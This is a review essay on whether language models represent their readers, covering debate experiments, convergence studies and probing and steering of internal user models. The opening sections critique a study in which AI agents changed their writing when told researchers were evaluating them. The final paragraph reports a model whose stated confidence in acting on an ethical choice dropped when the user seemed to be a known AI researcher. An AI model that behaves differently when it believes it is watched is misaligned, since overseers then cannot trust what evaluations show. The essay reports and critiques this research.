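The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat more of the words they have already used. *Type/Token Ratios* (Richards, 1987), which Covas and Hidalgo Toledo cite in support of the measure, showed that the ratio often failed to distinguish children at very different stages of language development, and attributed this to its dependence on sample size. The same problem affects Gröner and Chiou's results, in which GPT-4o's summaries for children had a lower ratio than people's summaries (0.66 against 0.75) but were nearly twice as long.

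*Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) gives a formula that allows a rough estimate of how much message length could affect the type-token ratio in the debates. In long texts, the ratio is proportional to L^(β−1), where L is the length and β is a constant below 1. This estimate assumes that β is 0.7. The agents with an audience wrote 34 more characters per message than the agents whom researchers were evaluating. If the extra length were spread evenly over the ten rounds, it would change the ratio by less than 1 per cent. If it all came in the last round, the messages in that round would be about 28 per cent longer and their ratio about 7 per cent lower. That would reduce a rise of 24.9 per cent to about 16 per cent, and this reduction is larger than the gap between the two conditions.

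That extreme case is unlikely, because the conditions diverged in the early rounds and were stable by the fourth. But message length varied widely within sessions. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo quote one message of 1,347 characters and another of 431. They report average length by session, not the length by round that would settle the matter.

The paper describes the third condition in the table inconsistently. In the methods section, an AI system observes and evaluates the agents. In the theory section, the same condition is a private setting, worded differently from the condition in which nobody is observing. The paper's conclusion that models respond more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones depends on the first description. Even if that description is right, the data barely support the conclusion, because the third condition did not differ significantly from any other.

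The replication is also puzzling because its averages match so closely. In three of the four repeated conditions, two separate runs of 20 sessions produced the same average to one decimal place. In the fourth, the averages differed by half a point. The sessions vary so much that independent runs should typically differ by one or two points. Until someone explains the close match, the replication does little to make the result more credible.

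The experiment also used only one model and one topic, a debate about AI consciousness. The notices described evaluators who were assessing how an AI represents its own nature, and who would therefore be interested in that debate. The notices might not have the same effect on a debate about an unrelated topic, such as parking charges.

### Whether a response to "researchers" is a model of researchers

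The notices are better than the prompts for the 2025 essays in one respect, because they describe an audience without specifying any features of style. Any change in style therefore comes from the model, but the model could still be responding to certain words. Phrases like "evaluated by researchers" occur mostly in formal documents, and a model that has learned this will write more formally after reading them, whether or not it has any information about what researchers are like.

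Covas and Hidalgo Toledo tried to rule out the possibility that the agents were merely responding to keywords. The notice that nobody was observing also contained the words "observed", "evaluated" and "researchers", but negated them. If the words alone caused the effect, this condition should have matched the observed ones. The idea is good, but the difference was not significant, so the test is inconclusive. The results are evidence against a simple effect of the word "researchers", because it appeared in the notices with both the largest and the smallest rise in vocabulary. Removing the researchers from the notice about evaluation also made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents were not responding to researchers in particular.

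The paper also claims support from Bell's theory of audience design because evaluators affected vocabulary more than a passive audience did. But Bell ranked audience members by whether the speaker addresses them, not by whether they evaluate the speaker. The agents addressed each other, and an "intended audience" is closer to an addressee than a silent monitor is, so Bell's theory can be read as predicting a larger effect from the audience. The audience did have a larger effect on message length, but not on vocabulary. Since the theory can be read to fit either result, neither gives it much support.

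Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the behaviour "functional strategic action" and don't claim that the agents had intentions. The term follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished talk that aims at mutual understanding from talk that aims at getting a result from other people. Their use of it requires only that the form of a message be adapted to its expected reception. By their own reading, the observed agents argued no better than the unobserved ones and only organised the same positions differently, with more numbered lists and bold headings. Even this weaker claim needs evidence that the audience would respond well to the changes, and nobody asked researchers which version they preferred.

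Panigrahi and August's results are better evidence that models fit their wording to a reader, because the wording changed in a direction that would suit the reader when the reader changed from a college student to a PhD student. But a model could also have learned to associate the phrase "college student" with simple writing. The experiments in this section show that models are sensitive to context, but not whether they also represent their audience. Researchers have investigated that question more directly by examining models' internal states.

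A better behavioural test would separate the label "researchers" from the facts about the readers. One version of the prompt could describe researchers without using the word, and others could keep the word and change what the researchers know. In the debates on consciousness, the agents often discussed integrated information theory. If they had a model of their readers, they should explain the theory to researchers in chemistry but assume that researchers in the philosophy of mind already know it.

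## Models that echo the style of the person they are talking to

A user's messages show how that user writes, so a chatbot could simply take up the user's words and sentence patterns without being given a description of its reader. Linguists call this shift towards a partner's language convergence. A model that converged would write casually to a casual user and formally to a formal one, so it would seem to be choosing a register to suit its reader. People converge too, and how much convergence shows about a model's intent depends partly on why people do it.

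### Why people converge

One explanation is social. According to the psychologist Howard Giles's accommodation theory, people move towards a partner's way of speaking to reduce the distance between them, and away from it to increase the distance. *Does Syntactic Alignment Effectively Influence How Speakers Are Perceived* explains that speakers should therefore match the grammar of people they like more closely than that of people they dislike. There is some evidence for this kind of effect. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* describes an experiment in which how much people matched a speaker's grammar varied with how similar they felt to the speaker and how standard they thought the speaker's accent was.

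The other main explanation doesn't require a social motive. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, the psychologists Pickering and Garrod (2004) argued that people converge largely through priming, in which hearing a word or structure makes it more available and so more likely to be used when the hearer speaks next. In one experiment they cite, an assistant posing as a volunteer described a picture as "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or as "the cowboy offering the robber the banana". The real volunteer then tended to use the same structure for a different picture. When researchers asked Dutch speakers "At what time do you close?", the answer tended to be "At five o'clock", while "What time do you close?" tended to get "Five o'clock".

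Pickering and Garrod think that this process is automatic, and that it usually brings two people to the same understanding of a situation without either of them working out what the other knows. Speakers can work that out, but it takes a lot of effort, so they mostly do it when there is a misunderstanding or when they want to deceive somebody.

Automatic matching can hinder communication. In one study, pairs of players described their positions in a maze to each other. When seven-year-olds had not understood a partner's description, they tended to stick with the partner's way of describing the maze. Older children and adults were twice as likely as the seven-year-olds to try a new one. The psychologist Holly Branigan, replying to Pickering and Garrod, gives the example of a doctor and a patient who both say "chronic" but mean different things by it, and who may never find out because they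 use the same word.

Priming and social motives can both lead people to match each other's grammar. Schoot, Hagoort and Segaert, in *Stronger syntactic alignment in the presence of an interlocutor*, found that people were more likely to match the grammar they had heard when they had a partner than when they did the task alone. The stronger effect does not mean that speakers adapt their grammar to their particular partner.

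Ostrand and Ferreira (2019), in *Repeat after us*, ran five experiments to test whether people match their sentence structure to the particular person they are talking to. Each participant met two experimenters, one who always used sentences like "The girl threw her sandwich to the lion" and one who always used sentences like "The girl threw the lion her sandwich". The participant then described pictures to each of them. In a combined analysis of 2,412 descriptions, participants used a structure 51.3 per cent of the time with the experimenter who always used it, and 50.9 per cent with the one who never did.

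The grammar the participants heard did affect the grammar they used. In the last experiment, they used the "to the lion" structure in 73 per cent of their descriptions if both experimenters had used only that structure, and in 43 per cent if neither had. They could also tell the two experimenters apart, and 95 per cent of the time they could say which of them had mentioned a given fact about herself. But they matched the mixture of grammar they had recently heard, whoever was listening. Ostrand and Ferreira suggest that people don't bother to match individuals when it wouldn't help, because any fluent listener understands both structures. However, the participants in the last experiment did no more matching for an experimenter with a heavy foreign accent, who might have found one of the structures harder.

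### When speakers allow for what a listener knows

Besides converging on a partner's style, a speaker can allow for what the partner knows, which looks much more like thinking about an audience. But people do this less than one might expect.

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had people describe objects to a listener who could see only part of what they saw. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, the speaker describes a triangle while looking at a smaller one beside it. Calling it "the big triangle" helps if the listener can also see the smaller one, but otherwise the listener has nothing to compare it with. Speakers often took the listener's view into account when they had time, but under time pressure they described the object from their own point of view. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what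 to say from what they know themselves, then check the plan for anything the listener wouldn't share.

Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, object that much of the evidence for self-centred speakers comes from experiments in which the partners could not interact naturally. In one, speakers retold stories to assistants who already knew the stories better than they did, so the speakers had no listeners' needs to consider. When Brennan and a colleague ran a similar study with listeners who didn't know the stories, the speakers' early choices of grammar did reflect the listeners' needs. Pickering and Garrod, in *The interactive-alignment model*, reply to their critics by defending the minimal role they had given to modelling other people.

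Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, offer a position between these two. In a recorded telephone call, a woman planning a party tells a friend that "Jessica's going to help" and does not explain who Jessica is. Horton and Gerrig think ordinary memory is often enough for such choices, because talking to a friend brings to mind the people and events the speaker associates with that friend. Her words can therefore suit the listener even if she did not consult a mental record of what the listener knows, or reason about the listener at all.

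People reliably tailor what they say to a particular listener when the task requires it, as when two people have agreed on a name for an odd shape and one of them then has to describe it to a stranger. But studies of convergence measure whether speakers match a partner's grammar, and people can do that without thinking about the partner at all, so it would be weak evidence of intent even if only people did it.

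### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, put models into existing dialogues to test whether they converge on the other speaker's style. The dialogues were everyday conversations written for learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. The model received at least the first five turns and then took over one of the two speakers, while the other speaker's lines stayed as they were. The researchers could then compare the model's reply with the original speaker's line at that point and with a random line from elsewhere in the collection. They tested eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, for a total of 16 models.

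They compared each reply with the turn before it in four ways:

- Length: how close the two turns are in number of words.
- Function words: how close they are in their use of nine classes, such as articles, pronouns and negations.
- Proper nouns: how many names the reply shares with the turn before.
- Reuse of words: how many of the different words in the reply also occur in the turn before. The paper reports the reverse, the share of new words.

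For length, the score is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two turns. Two turns of equal length score 1. In one of the learner dialogues, a customer buying flowers says "I will take ten." The original reply was "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" The largest base Llama wrote "Do you want them delivered?" The customer's turn has 4 words, the person's reply has 10 and the model's has 5:

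Person: 1 − |10 − 4| / (10 + 4) = 1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57

Model: 1 − |5 − 4| / (5 + 4) = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89

The model converges much more, although the person's question is just as good a reply.

The same formula scores function words, using each class's share of the turn instead of length. The customer used no quantifier (a word like "some" or "many"), so the person's "some" counts as a failure to match, while the model's reply matches because it has no quantifiers either. Blevins and colleagues use this exchange to show that part of the base models' apparent convergence may come from using less common word classes too rarely, whatever the partner has said.

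The table gives the results for the learner dialogues. Each range covers the eight models of one type, and a higher number always means a closer match.

| Measure | Random line | Original speaker | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Function words | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Shared proper nouns | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 3.7–6.7% |
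| Reused words | 21% | 24% | 31–34% | 24–30% |

On some of these measures, people's replies barely differ from randomly chosen lines. In the film scripts, replies matched the previous turn significantly better than chance on only one of the nine classes of function word, auxiliary verbs. This may be because screenwriters wrote both sides of the conversations.

Across the three collections there were 48 combinations of model and dialogue type. Models reused words from the previous turn significantly more than people did in 79.2 per cent of them, and matched its length significantly more closely in 62.5 per cent. The length figure is doubtful because the paper prints the same 16 length scores, to five decimal places, for the film scripts and the radio interviews, and two such different collections could not have produced identical scores. The reuse figure agrees with the printed scores, which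 show 38 cases out of 48.

Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models, so their convergence was often closer to people's. The main exception was proper nouns, which the tuned models repeated from the previous turn far more often than people did in the learner dialogues and film scripts.

Blevins and colleagues attribute the convergence to the way models learn. Most documents keep to one style, often because they have one author, so a program that has learned to continue documents will continue in the style it finds. The models' first replies in their study fit this explanation, because they were mostly closer to the earlier lines of the character the model had taken over than to the partner's lines, as people's replies were. The models were continuing their character's style as well as picking up their partner's.

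### Grammar in the same replies

A later analysis of these replies seems to reverse the finding about instruction tuning. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) examined the grammatical structure of the learner dialogues instead of their words. A program broke every sentence down into rules. "The reader reviewed the paper" uses three: a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and a verb phrase made of a past-tense verb and a noun phrase. The reply "The editor rejected the book" would reuse all three, though the only word the sentences share is "the".

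At each of 1,901 points in the dialogues, Eberstadt checked which rules from the preceding turn appeared in the reply. The base models reused between 14 and 17 per cent of those rules, and the tuned models between 19 and 26 per cent. The tuned version reused more than its base version in all eight pairs, and every tuned model reused more than the people it had replaced.

However, a reply that uses more grammar rules is more likely to contain any given rule, so Eberstadt repeated the comparisons while holding constant the number of different rules in the reply. The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means that the model named first was more likely to reuse a rule. The ranges cover the eight models of each type.

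| Comparison | Replies as written | Amount of structure held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned models against base models | 1.56 | 0.604 |
| Base models against people | 0.97–1.27 | 1.98–2.51 |
| Tuned models against people | 1.49–2.22 | 0.92–1.69 |

If a base model had a 16 per cent chance of reusing a rule, an odds ratio of 1.56 would give the tuned version a chance of about 23 per cent, and one of 0.604 a chance of about 10 per cent. The tuned models overlap more with the previous turn because their replies contain more structure. For the same amount of structure, the base models reuse more of the previous turn than the tuned models do, and far more than people do.

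A comparison with unrelated turns supports this reading. The tuned models' replies also shared more rules with a turn from a different conversation than the base models' replies did, and they could not have been copying that turn. Every model's replies overlapped more with the real turn, but the increase was smaller for the tuned models.

None of this isolates grammar completely. A reply usually has the same topic as the turn before it, and some grammatical structures are more common with certain topics. Eberstadt points out that holding the amount of structure constant only describes the replies, because how much a model writes is itself a result of its training.

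### Why the two analyses seem to disagree

Blevins and colleagues found less convergence after instruction tuning, while Eberstadt's first comparison found more. Much of the disagreement comes from their different denominators. For reuse of words, Blevins and colleagues measure the share of the reply that comes from the previous turn, while Eberstadt's first comparison uses the share of the previous turn that reappears in the reply. A longer reply tends to lower the first figure and raise the second.

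An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that the previous turn contains 10 items, which could be words or grammatical rules.

| | Items in the reply | Items shared with the previous turn | Share of the reply that is reused | Share of the previous turn that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Tuned model | 12 | 3 | 25% | 30% |

The tuned model repeats more of its partner's turn in total, but it also adds much more text of its own. When Eberstadt adjusts for the size of the reply, base models copy more, which matches the result for reused words. Blevins and colleagues suggest that tuning encourages models to add new information, which would explain both findings.

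If convergence is a sign of intent, the same replies would show that tuning increased a model's intent or reduced it, depending on which denominator is used. The idea of intent doesn't determine which denominator is right.

### Conversations with real users

In these experiments, the partner was a fixed script. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, from when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Blevins measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a feature when the previous message contained it. In English, a negation such as "not" in the user's message raised the chance of one in ChatGPT's reply by 21 percentage points above its overall rate. A negation from ChatGPT raised the chance of one in the user's next message by 8 points.

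Averaged over nine classes of function word, the effect was 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. For 100 common nouns, it was 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. In all eight languages, ChatGPT converged more than its users did. The users' figures were close to those for people talking to each other in English, which were 2.0 to 3.6 points for function words and 10 to 13 for nouns.

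The gap for nouns probably exaggerates ChatGPT's tendency to echo, because an answer to a question about a contract has to mention the contract. Blevins partly addresses this, since people giving technical support online were also answering questions, and they converged on nouns by only 10 points. But the ChatGPT conversations contained more than ten times as much text as the support conversations for the same number of turns, and a long answer has more room to repeat nouns from the question. Length therefore complicates this comparison much as it did Eberstadt's.

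Users' language also shifted towards the program's about as much as it would towards a person's, although they presumably knew they were writing to a program. This is easier to explain if convergence is largely automatic than if it comes from considering what the partner needs.

### What excess does to the proxy

ChatGPT's style responded less than people's did, and Dentella and colleagues treated this as a sign that it lacks communicative intent. In the learner dialogues, the base models took about a third of their words from the previous turn, while the original speakers took about a quarter. If the size of the response measured intent, these models, which only continue text, would have more communicative intent than the people they replaced. Blevins and colleagues, who found this difference, take it as a hint that models and people converge for very different reasons.

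The proxy gives inconsistent results even if a departure from the human amount in either direction counts against intent. Counting too much repetition against intent makes some sense, since a person who kept repeating your words back to you would seem to be mocking you or not listening. But three of the tuned Gemma models, one with only 4 billion parameters, came within half a percentage point of the human figure for reused words in the learner dialogues, while repeating proper nouns about four times as often as people did. They would have human intent judged by reused words but not by proper nouns. The human amount also varied from one collection of dialogues to the next.

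The 2025 experiment gave ChatGPT almost no style to echo, but in ordinary use, echoing a partner and varying register are hard to tell apart. A model that copies its users' function words will produce informal text for some people and formal text for others. Anyone who compared the texts without seeing the users' messages would find that the register varied, and might think the model had a sense of its audience.

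Purpose shows more clearly when a speaker chooses not to match the other person's style. Suppose the woman who missed her hearing types "ugh train died, missed the whole thing" into a court's online help service. A reply in the same style would score well on every measure in this section. She would get more help from a plain sentence telling her which form to send and by when, though it would score badly. To write that sentence, the service needs some information about what she needs, which it can't get by copying her style.

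## Whether a chatbot holds an internal picture of its user

A user model is an LLM's internal representation of the person it is talking to. Replies alone rarely show whether a chatbot has one, because a chatbot that answers a child in simple words may only be echoing the child's style. With open models, researchers can look for a user model more directly by examining and altering the LLM's internal activity while it writes.

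### Linear probes and steering

As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers turns every word piece into a list of numbers, about 4,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters. These lists make up the model's internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to predict a piece of information from that state, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations whose users they have labelled, for example as children or adults.

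In an invented example, the state has only three numbers, and training has given the probe the weights 2, −1 and 0. A positive total means "child" and a negative total means "adult". For the state (1, 3, 2), the total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = −1, so the probe outputs "adult".

Steering means changing the state while the model writes. One way is to add the probe's weights to the state, which here gives (1 + 2, 3 − 1, 2 + 0) = (3, 2, 2). The total is now 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4, so the probe's output changes to "child". The researchers then let the model continue from the altered state and check whether its reply now suits a child.

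A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains information about the user, but the state holds traces of much of the conversation, and many of them may not affect the reply. Steering tests whether the information has an effect by changing the state while the conversation stays the same, so any change in the reply must come from the change in the state.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, require both kinds of evidence. They add that a model's picture of its user can be wrong, so researchers should compare it with the model's behaviour rather than with the facts about the user. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro. Choi and colleagues call this a revealed belief that the user is French, whether or not she is.

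### Probes for age, gender, education and status

Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University. They wanted to know whether the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat represents four attributes of its user: age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Few real conversations are labeled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play users of each kind, generating between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

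The researchers trained two sets of probes on the model's internal state. For the reading probes, they added a sentence about an attribute of the user, such as age, after the conversation and recorded the state at that point. These probes identified the attribute in 94 to 98 per cent of the conversations. For the control probes, which they used to steer the model, they recorded the state at the end of the user's message. These were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

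The added sentence makes the higher figures harder to interpret, because it directs the model to the attribute the researchers are looking for. The reading probes may only show what the model can infer about a user when prompted to. The control probes are better evidence of what it has inferred when it writes an ordinary reply.

### What the wording gives away

More seriously, the same scores may be possible without any language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, the score a simple program can reach using only some basic description of the input.

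Suppose a researcher has ten conversations, five with children and five with adults. Four of the children mention homework and none of the adults do. A program that answers "child" when it finds the word "homework" and "adult" otherwise will be right nine times out of ten. If a probe is also right nine times out of ten, its score is no evidence that the model represents children, because the probe might be detecting traces of the word "homework" in the model's state. Only the remaining tenth, which Garg calls the headroom, could provide evidence that the model represents more than the word.

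To calculate this floor for the 2024 conversations, Garg used a program that counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The second-to-last column gives the program's score when it was trained on the users played by GPT-3.5 and tested on those played by Llama. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common group.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording only | Wording only, GPT-3.5 to Llama | Chance |
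|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | – | 33% |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% | 33% |

Every reading probe is within the margin of error of the wording-only score, and every control probe is below it. Garg also expresses a probe's score as a share of the headroom:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

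The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, taken here as 1. For gender, the reading probe closes (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 of the gap between 0.92 and the ceiling. Because that gap is only 0.08, a difference of a point or two changes this figure greatly, so the plain comparison in the table is more informative.

The wording reveals so much because a chatbot played the users, and a chatbot told to play a child is likely to bring up childish things. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already objected that the 2024 conversations conveyed the users' attributes mostly through stereotypes. The lower scores in the GPT-3.5 to Llama column also indicate that some of the clues were habits of the chatbot playing the user, unrelated to age or gender.

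None of this shows that the chatbot lacks a user model, as Garg says. A person reading these conversations would also judge the users' ages from their words, and would presumably score about as well as the word-counting program. A score of 98 per cent is about as likely with a user model as without one, so it should hardly change anyone's belief about whether the chatbot has one.

A fair test needs conversations in which the wording does not give the attribute away. For example, a user who writes that she was at school when the Berlin Wall came down reveals her rough age only to a reader who knows the date. Garg found that probes can pass a similar test for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on sentences comparing two numbers were right about translations from Spanish 97 per cent of the time. A program trained on the wording of the same sentences was right 49 per cent of the time,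 no better than guessing.

### What the steering results still show

Chen and colleagues also steered the model in 2024, and its answers changed as they had predicted on 93 to 100 per cent of the test questions, depending on the attribute. In one example, the model answered the same question about flights to Hawaii differently depending on whether the researchers had moved its internal state towards a richer or a poorer user.

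Garg's criticism doesn't apply to this result, because the conversation has the same words in both cases and a program that only counted them would give the same answer both times. Something in the model's state affects the reply, and the probes found a direction in which to change that state.

It is less clear what that direction represents, because the researchers chose its label. If the role-played poor users talked a lot about saving money, a direction learned from them might represent the topic of thrift rather than the user's income. Steering along it would still produce advice for cheaper travel. The researchers ran into a similar problem with non-binary users, whom they originally included but dropped partly because the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

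Another worry is that steering might force the model into a state that no conversation would produce. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, addressed this. Across 120 requests, steering had the same effects on the replies as telling the model about the user in the prompt. When the team gradually raised the user's status in the model's internal representation, the model suggested gradually more expensive items. This is what one would expect if steering changed something the model ordinarily uses.

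The follow-up also tested the probes on comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender. Without further training, the probes identified it correctly 89.5 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than the role-played conversations, because the probes could not rely on habits of the chatbots that played the users. But Chen and colleagues give no score for predicting gender from the comments' wording alone, and a phrase such as "my husband" would make a writer's gender easy to guess.

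### Removing part of the state

Removing something already in a model's state is a better test of whether the model ordinarily relies on it than adding something, which shows only that the addition can affect a reply. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used removal to study film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, and ended every conversation with the same request for five films. The users never stated their race, gender or age.

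For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's state after the neutral conversation from its state after the one with cues, and measured the size of the difference relative to the state after the request alone. In five models, they compared this relative size with how much the recommended films changed. The correlation reached 0.87 for one model and one set of cues, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was much weaker where the films did not change, as with cues associated with white users.

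The topic of conversation may also explain this correlation. If a user talks about Korean food, the model may suggest Korean films because the conversation was about Korea, regardless of any picture it holds of the user. A longer discussion of Korea would then produce both a larger difference inside the model and more suggestions of Korean films.

Their next experiment is less open to this doubt. They averaged the internal differences over many conversations, with cues ranging from food to hobbies to cultural references. Averaging weakens what is specific to one topic and keeps what the cues for a group have in common. Then, while the model was writing, they removed the part of its internal state that lay along this average direction. This could suppress the change in the films, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics, and mostly without harming the model's performance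 on general tests. But in some models, removing the effect of one attribute also disturbed the effects of others.

The models therefore appear to use something the cues for a group have in common. This could be a belief that the user belongs to the group, or an association between the cues and the films that people connect with the group.

### A user vector from real conversations

Researchers had chosen the cues and labels in all of these experiments. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, instead let the model's own answers determine what to look for. They used about 27,000 real conversations with chatbots and about 31,000 prompts written to get round safety training. Their method works as follows:

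1. Show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, education and trust in AI. Record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. Take the model's internal state at the end of the conversation, *h*₁, and compress it into a vector of 128 numbers, *v* = A*h*₁.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation. Add the vector to its state, *h*₂, to give *h*₂ + B*v*.
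4. Adjust A and B until the second copy's probabilities match the first copy's as closely as possible.

The second copy has not seen the conversation, so it can match the first copy's answers about a particular user only by using the 128 numbers. Probes could read the model's answers from these numbers almost as well as from the full state, which is 32 times as large.

Holmov and colleagues steered the model by subtracting the average vector for one kind of user, such as those the model took to be men, from the average for another kind and adding the difference to the model's state. They then repeated the questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, this flipped 78 per cent of the model's stated beliefs about the user to the intended answer. Ordinary steering, which uses the full state instead of the vector, flipped 21 per cent, and adding a random vector of the same size flipped 13 per cent. The advantage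 over ordinary steering was smaller on the other two models, at about 23 points for OLMo 3 and 13 for Qwen 3. Qwen's answers were also easily changed, since a random vector flipped 27 per cent of them.

The gap between 78 and 21 per cent partly reflects how the researchers built the vector. They trained A and B to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then measured success with the same kind of question. Ordinary steering had no such training. The result shows that a compact part of the state can control the model's answers to questions about its user. It is weaker evidence about ordinary replies, for which the paper mostly gives illustrations, such as a changed film recommendation. However, steering the model's estimate of a user's intentions also changed how often it refused requests.

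On Llama, steering one attribute also flipped an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other 12. This may mean that the method is imprecise, but a real change of belief would also affect answers about related attributes. Someone who learns that a stranger is a university graduate, for example, will also revise their guess about her income. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to check whether steering mainly changes answers about related attributes or changes answers about unrelated ones just as much.

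Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on explicit cues, which are sentences about the user placed before an ordinary request. The table shows the scores of these and other probes on Llama. Each score is an average over the possible answers and reflects both misses and false alarms, with 1 being perfect.

| What the probe learned from | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on conversations without added cues |
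|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Conversations, full state | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Conversations, 128 numbers | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A probe that detects stated facts almost perfectly is therefore poor at detecting what a model infers about users who don't state them. This fits Garg's criticism, because a probe trained on set phrases may learn to detect the phrases. However, some of the drop may come from the two tests defining the right answer differently. The test with explicit cues uses the fact stated in the cue, while the test with conversations uses the model's own multiple-choice answer.

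### Stereotypes against stated facts

A belief about a person should depend mainly on the best evidence about that person. If a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, a model should still represent him as a man. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models' internal states follow this principle. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what each user revealed. Some users introduced themselves with their age, gender, race or social status, and others did not. In six further rounds, the users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group.

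The probes were trained only on the introductions, including some that revealed nothing, so they could not have learned to associate clothing design with women. When users stated a fact and then discussed neutral topics, the models mostly retained it. For Llama 3.1, the probes were still right more than 90 per cent of the time at the end of the conversation.

Stereotyped topics had a large effect when users said nothing about their identity. The probe identified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 7.4 per cent of neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of conversations about stereotypically Asian things. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. Yet the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group when the user asked, "What is my race?" The effect appeared indirectly, as when Llama followed one such conversation with a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture,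 with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. For Gemma, this happened with non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56 to 74 per cent of the time and the stated group only 24 to 39 per cent. Llama retained most stated facts, but the probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of Llama's conversations.

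When users had stated their group, steering the models back towards it worked well. But for users who had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions. If the direction had represented how much information the models had about the user, this steering should have made the answers more neutral.

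These results count against the models keeping a careful record of each user, but not against every kind of user model, since people also let stereotypes influence their impressions, sometimes even when they know better. The probes also seem not to have always been reliable. In neutral conversations, for instance, they tended to classify the users of both Llama and Gemma as children.

### A picture of a person or a switch between styles

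The direction that researchers steer along might represent a belief about a particular person, or it might only move the model towards the wording and content that its training text associates with some kind of person. In the second case, the word "homework" would make child-friendly writing more likely without anything in the model representing the user as a child. Steering would change the replies in either case.

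One piece of evidence for belief comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained a second LLM to answer questions about the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. In real conversations, its answers matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time and the gender implied by Llama's later replies 73 per cent of the time. A belief would fit this pattern, since it can be false and still shape the replies. But a switch set off by the wrong cue would produce the same pattern.

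The model's apparent beliefs about its user also depend on how it is tested. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Holmov and colleagues used probes to decode the average user vector for Llama 3.1 8B and found that it represented a man, though with low confidence. The two teams used different conversations, so their results are not strictly contradictory. Still, a model with a single picture of its user should not favour women in stories and men in multiple-choice questions. The difference would be easier to explain if the model had separate associations for each task.

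The vectors also differed little between users. In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the average similarity between vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average vector represented a middle-income European man with no interest in politics. The method therefore extracts mostly a default user, with a smaller part specific to the person in the conversation.

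A picture of one person should also combine several facts about that person. Yan and colleagues tested conversations with cues to two attributes, such as race and age. Inside the model, the two effects mostly added together, but the change in the recommended films was 28 to 38 per cent smaller than the sum of the changes each cue produced alone. The model could recommend only five films, so a film that matched one cue took the place of one that could have matched the other. This would happen even if the model responded to each cue independently, so the smaller change does not show that the model formed an overall impression.

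If a chatbot only switched between *kinds* of users, it would not respond differently to one individual than to others of the same kind. For *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave recent models the names and email addresses of 280 real or invented users, along with tasks unrelated to the user's identity. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really do it. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence was 5 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. The average drop was 1.4 points for well-known people in AI and smaller for invented people at the same organisations.

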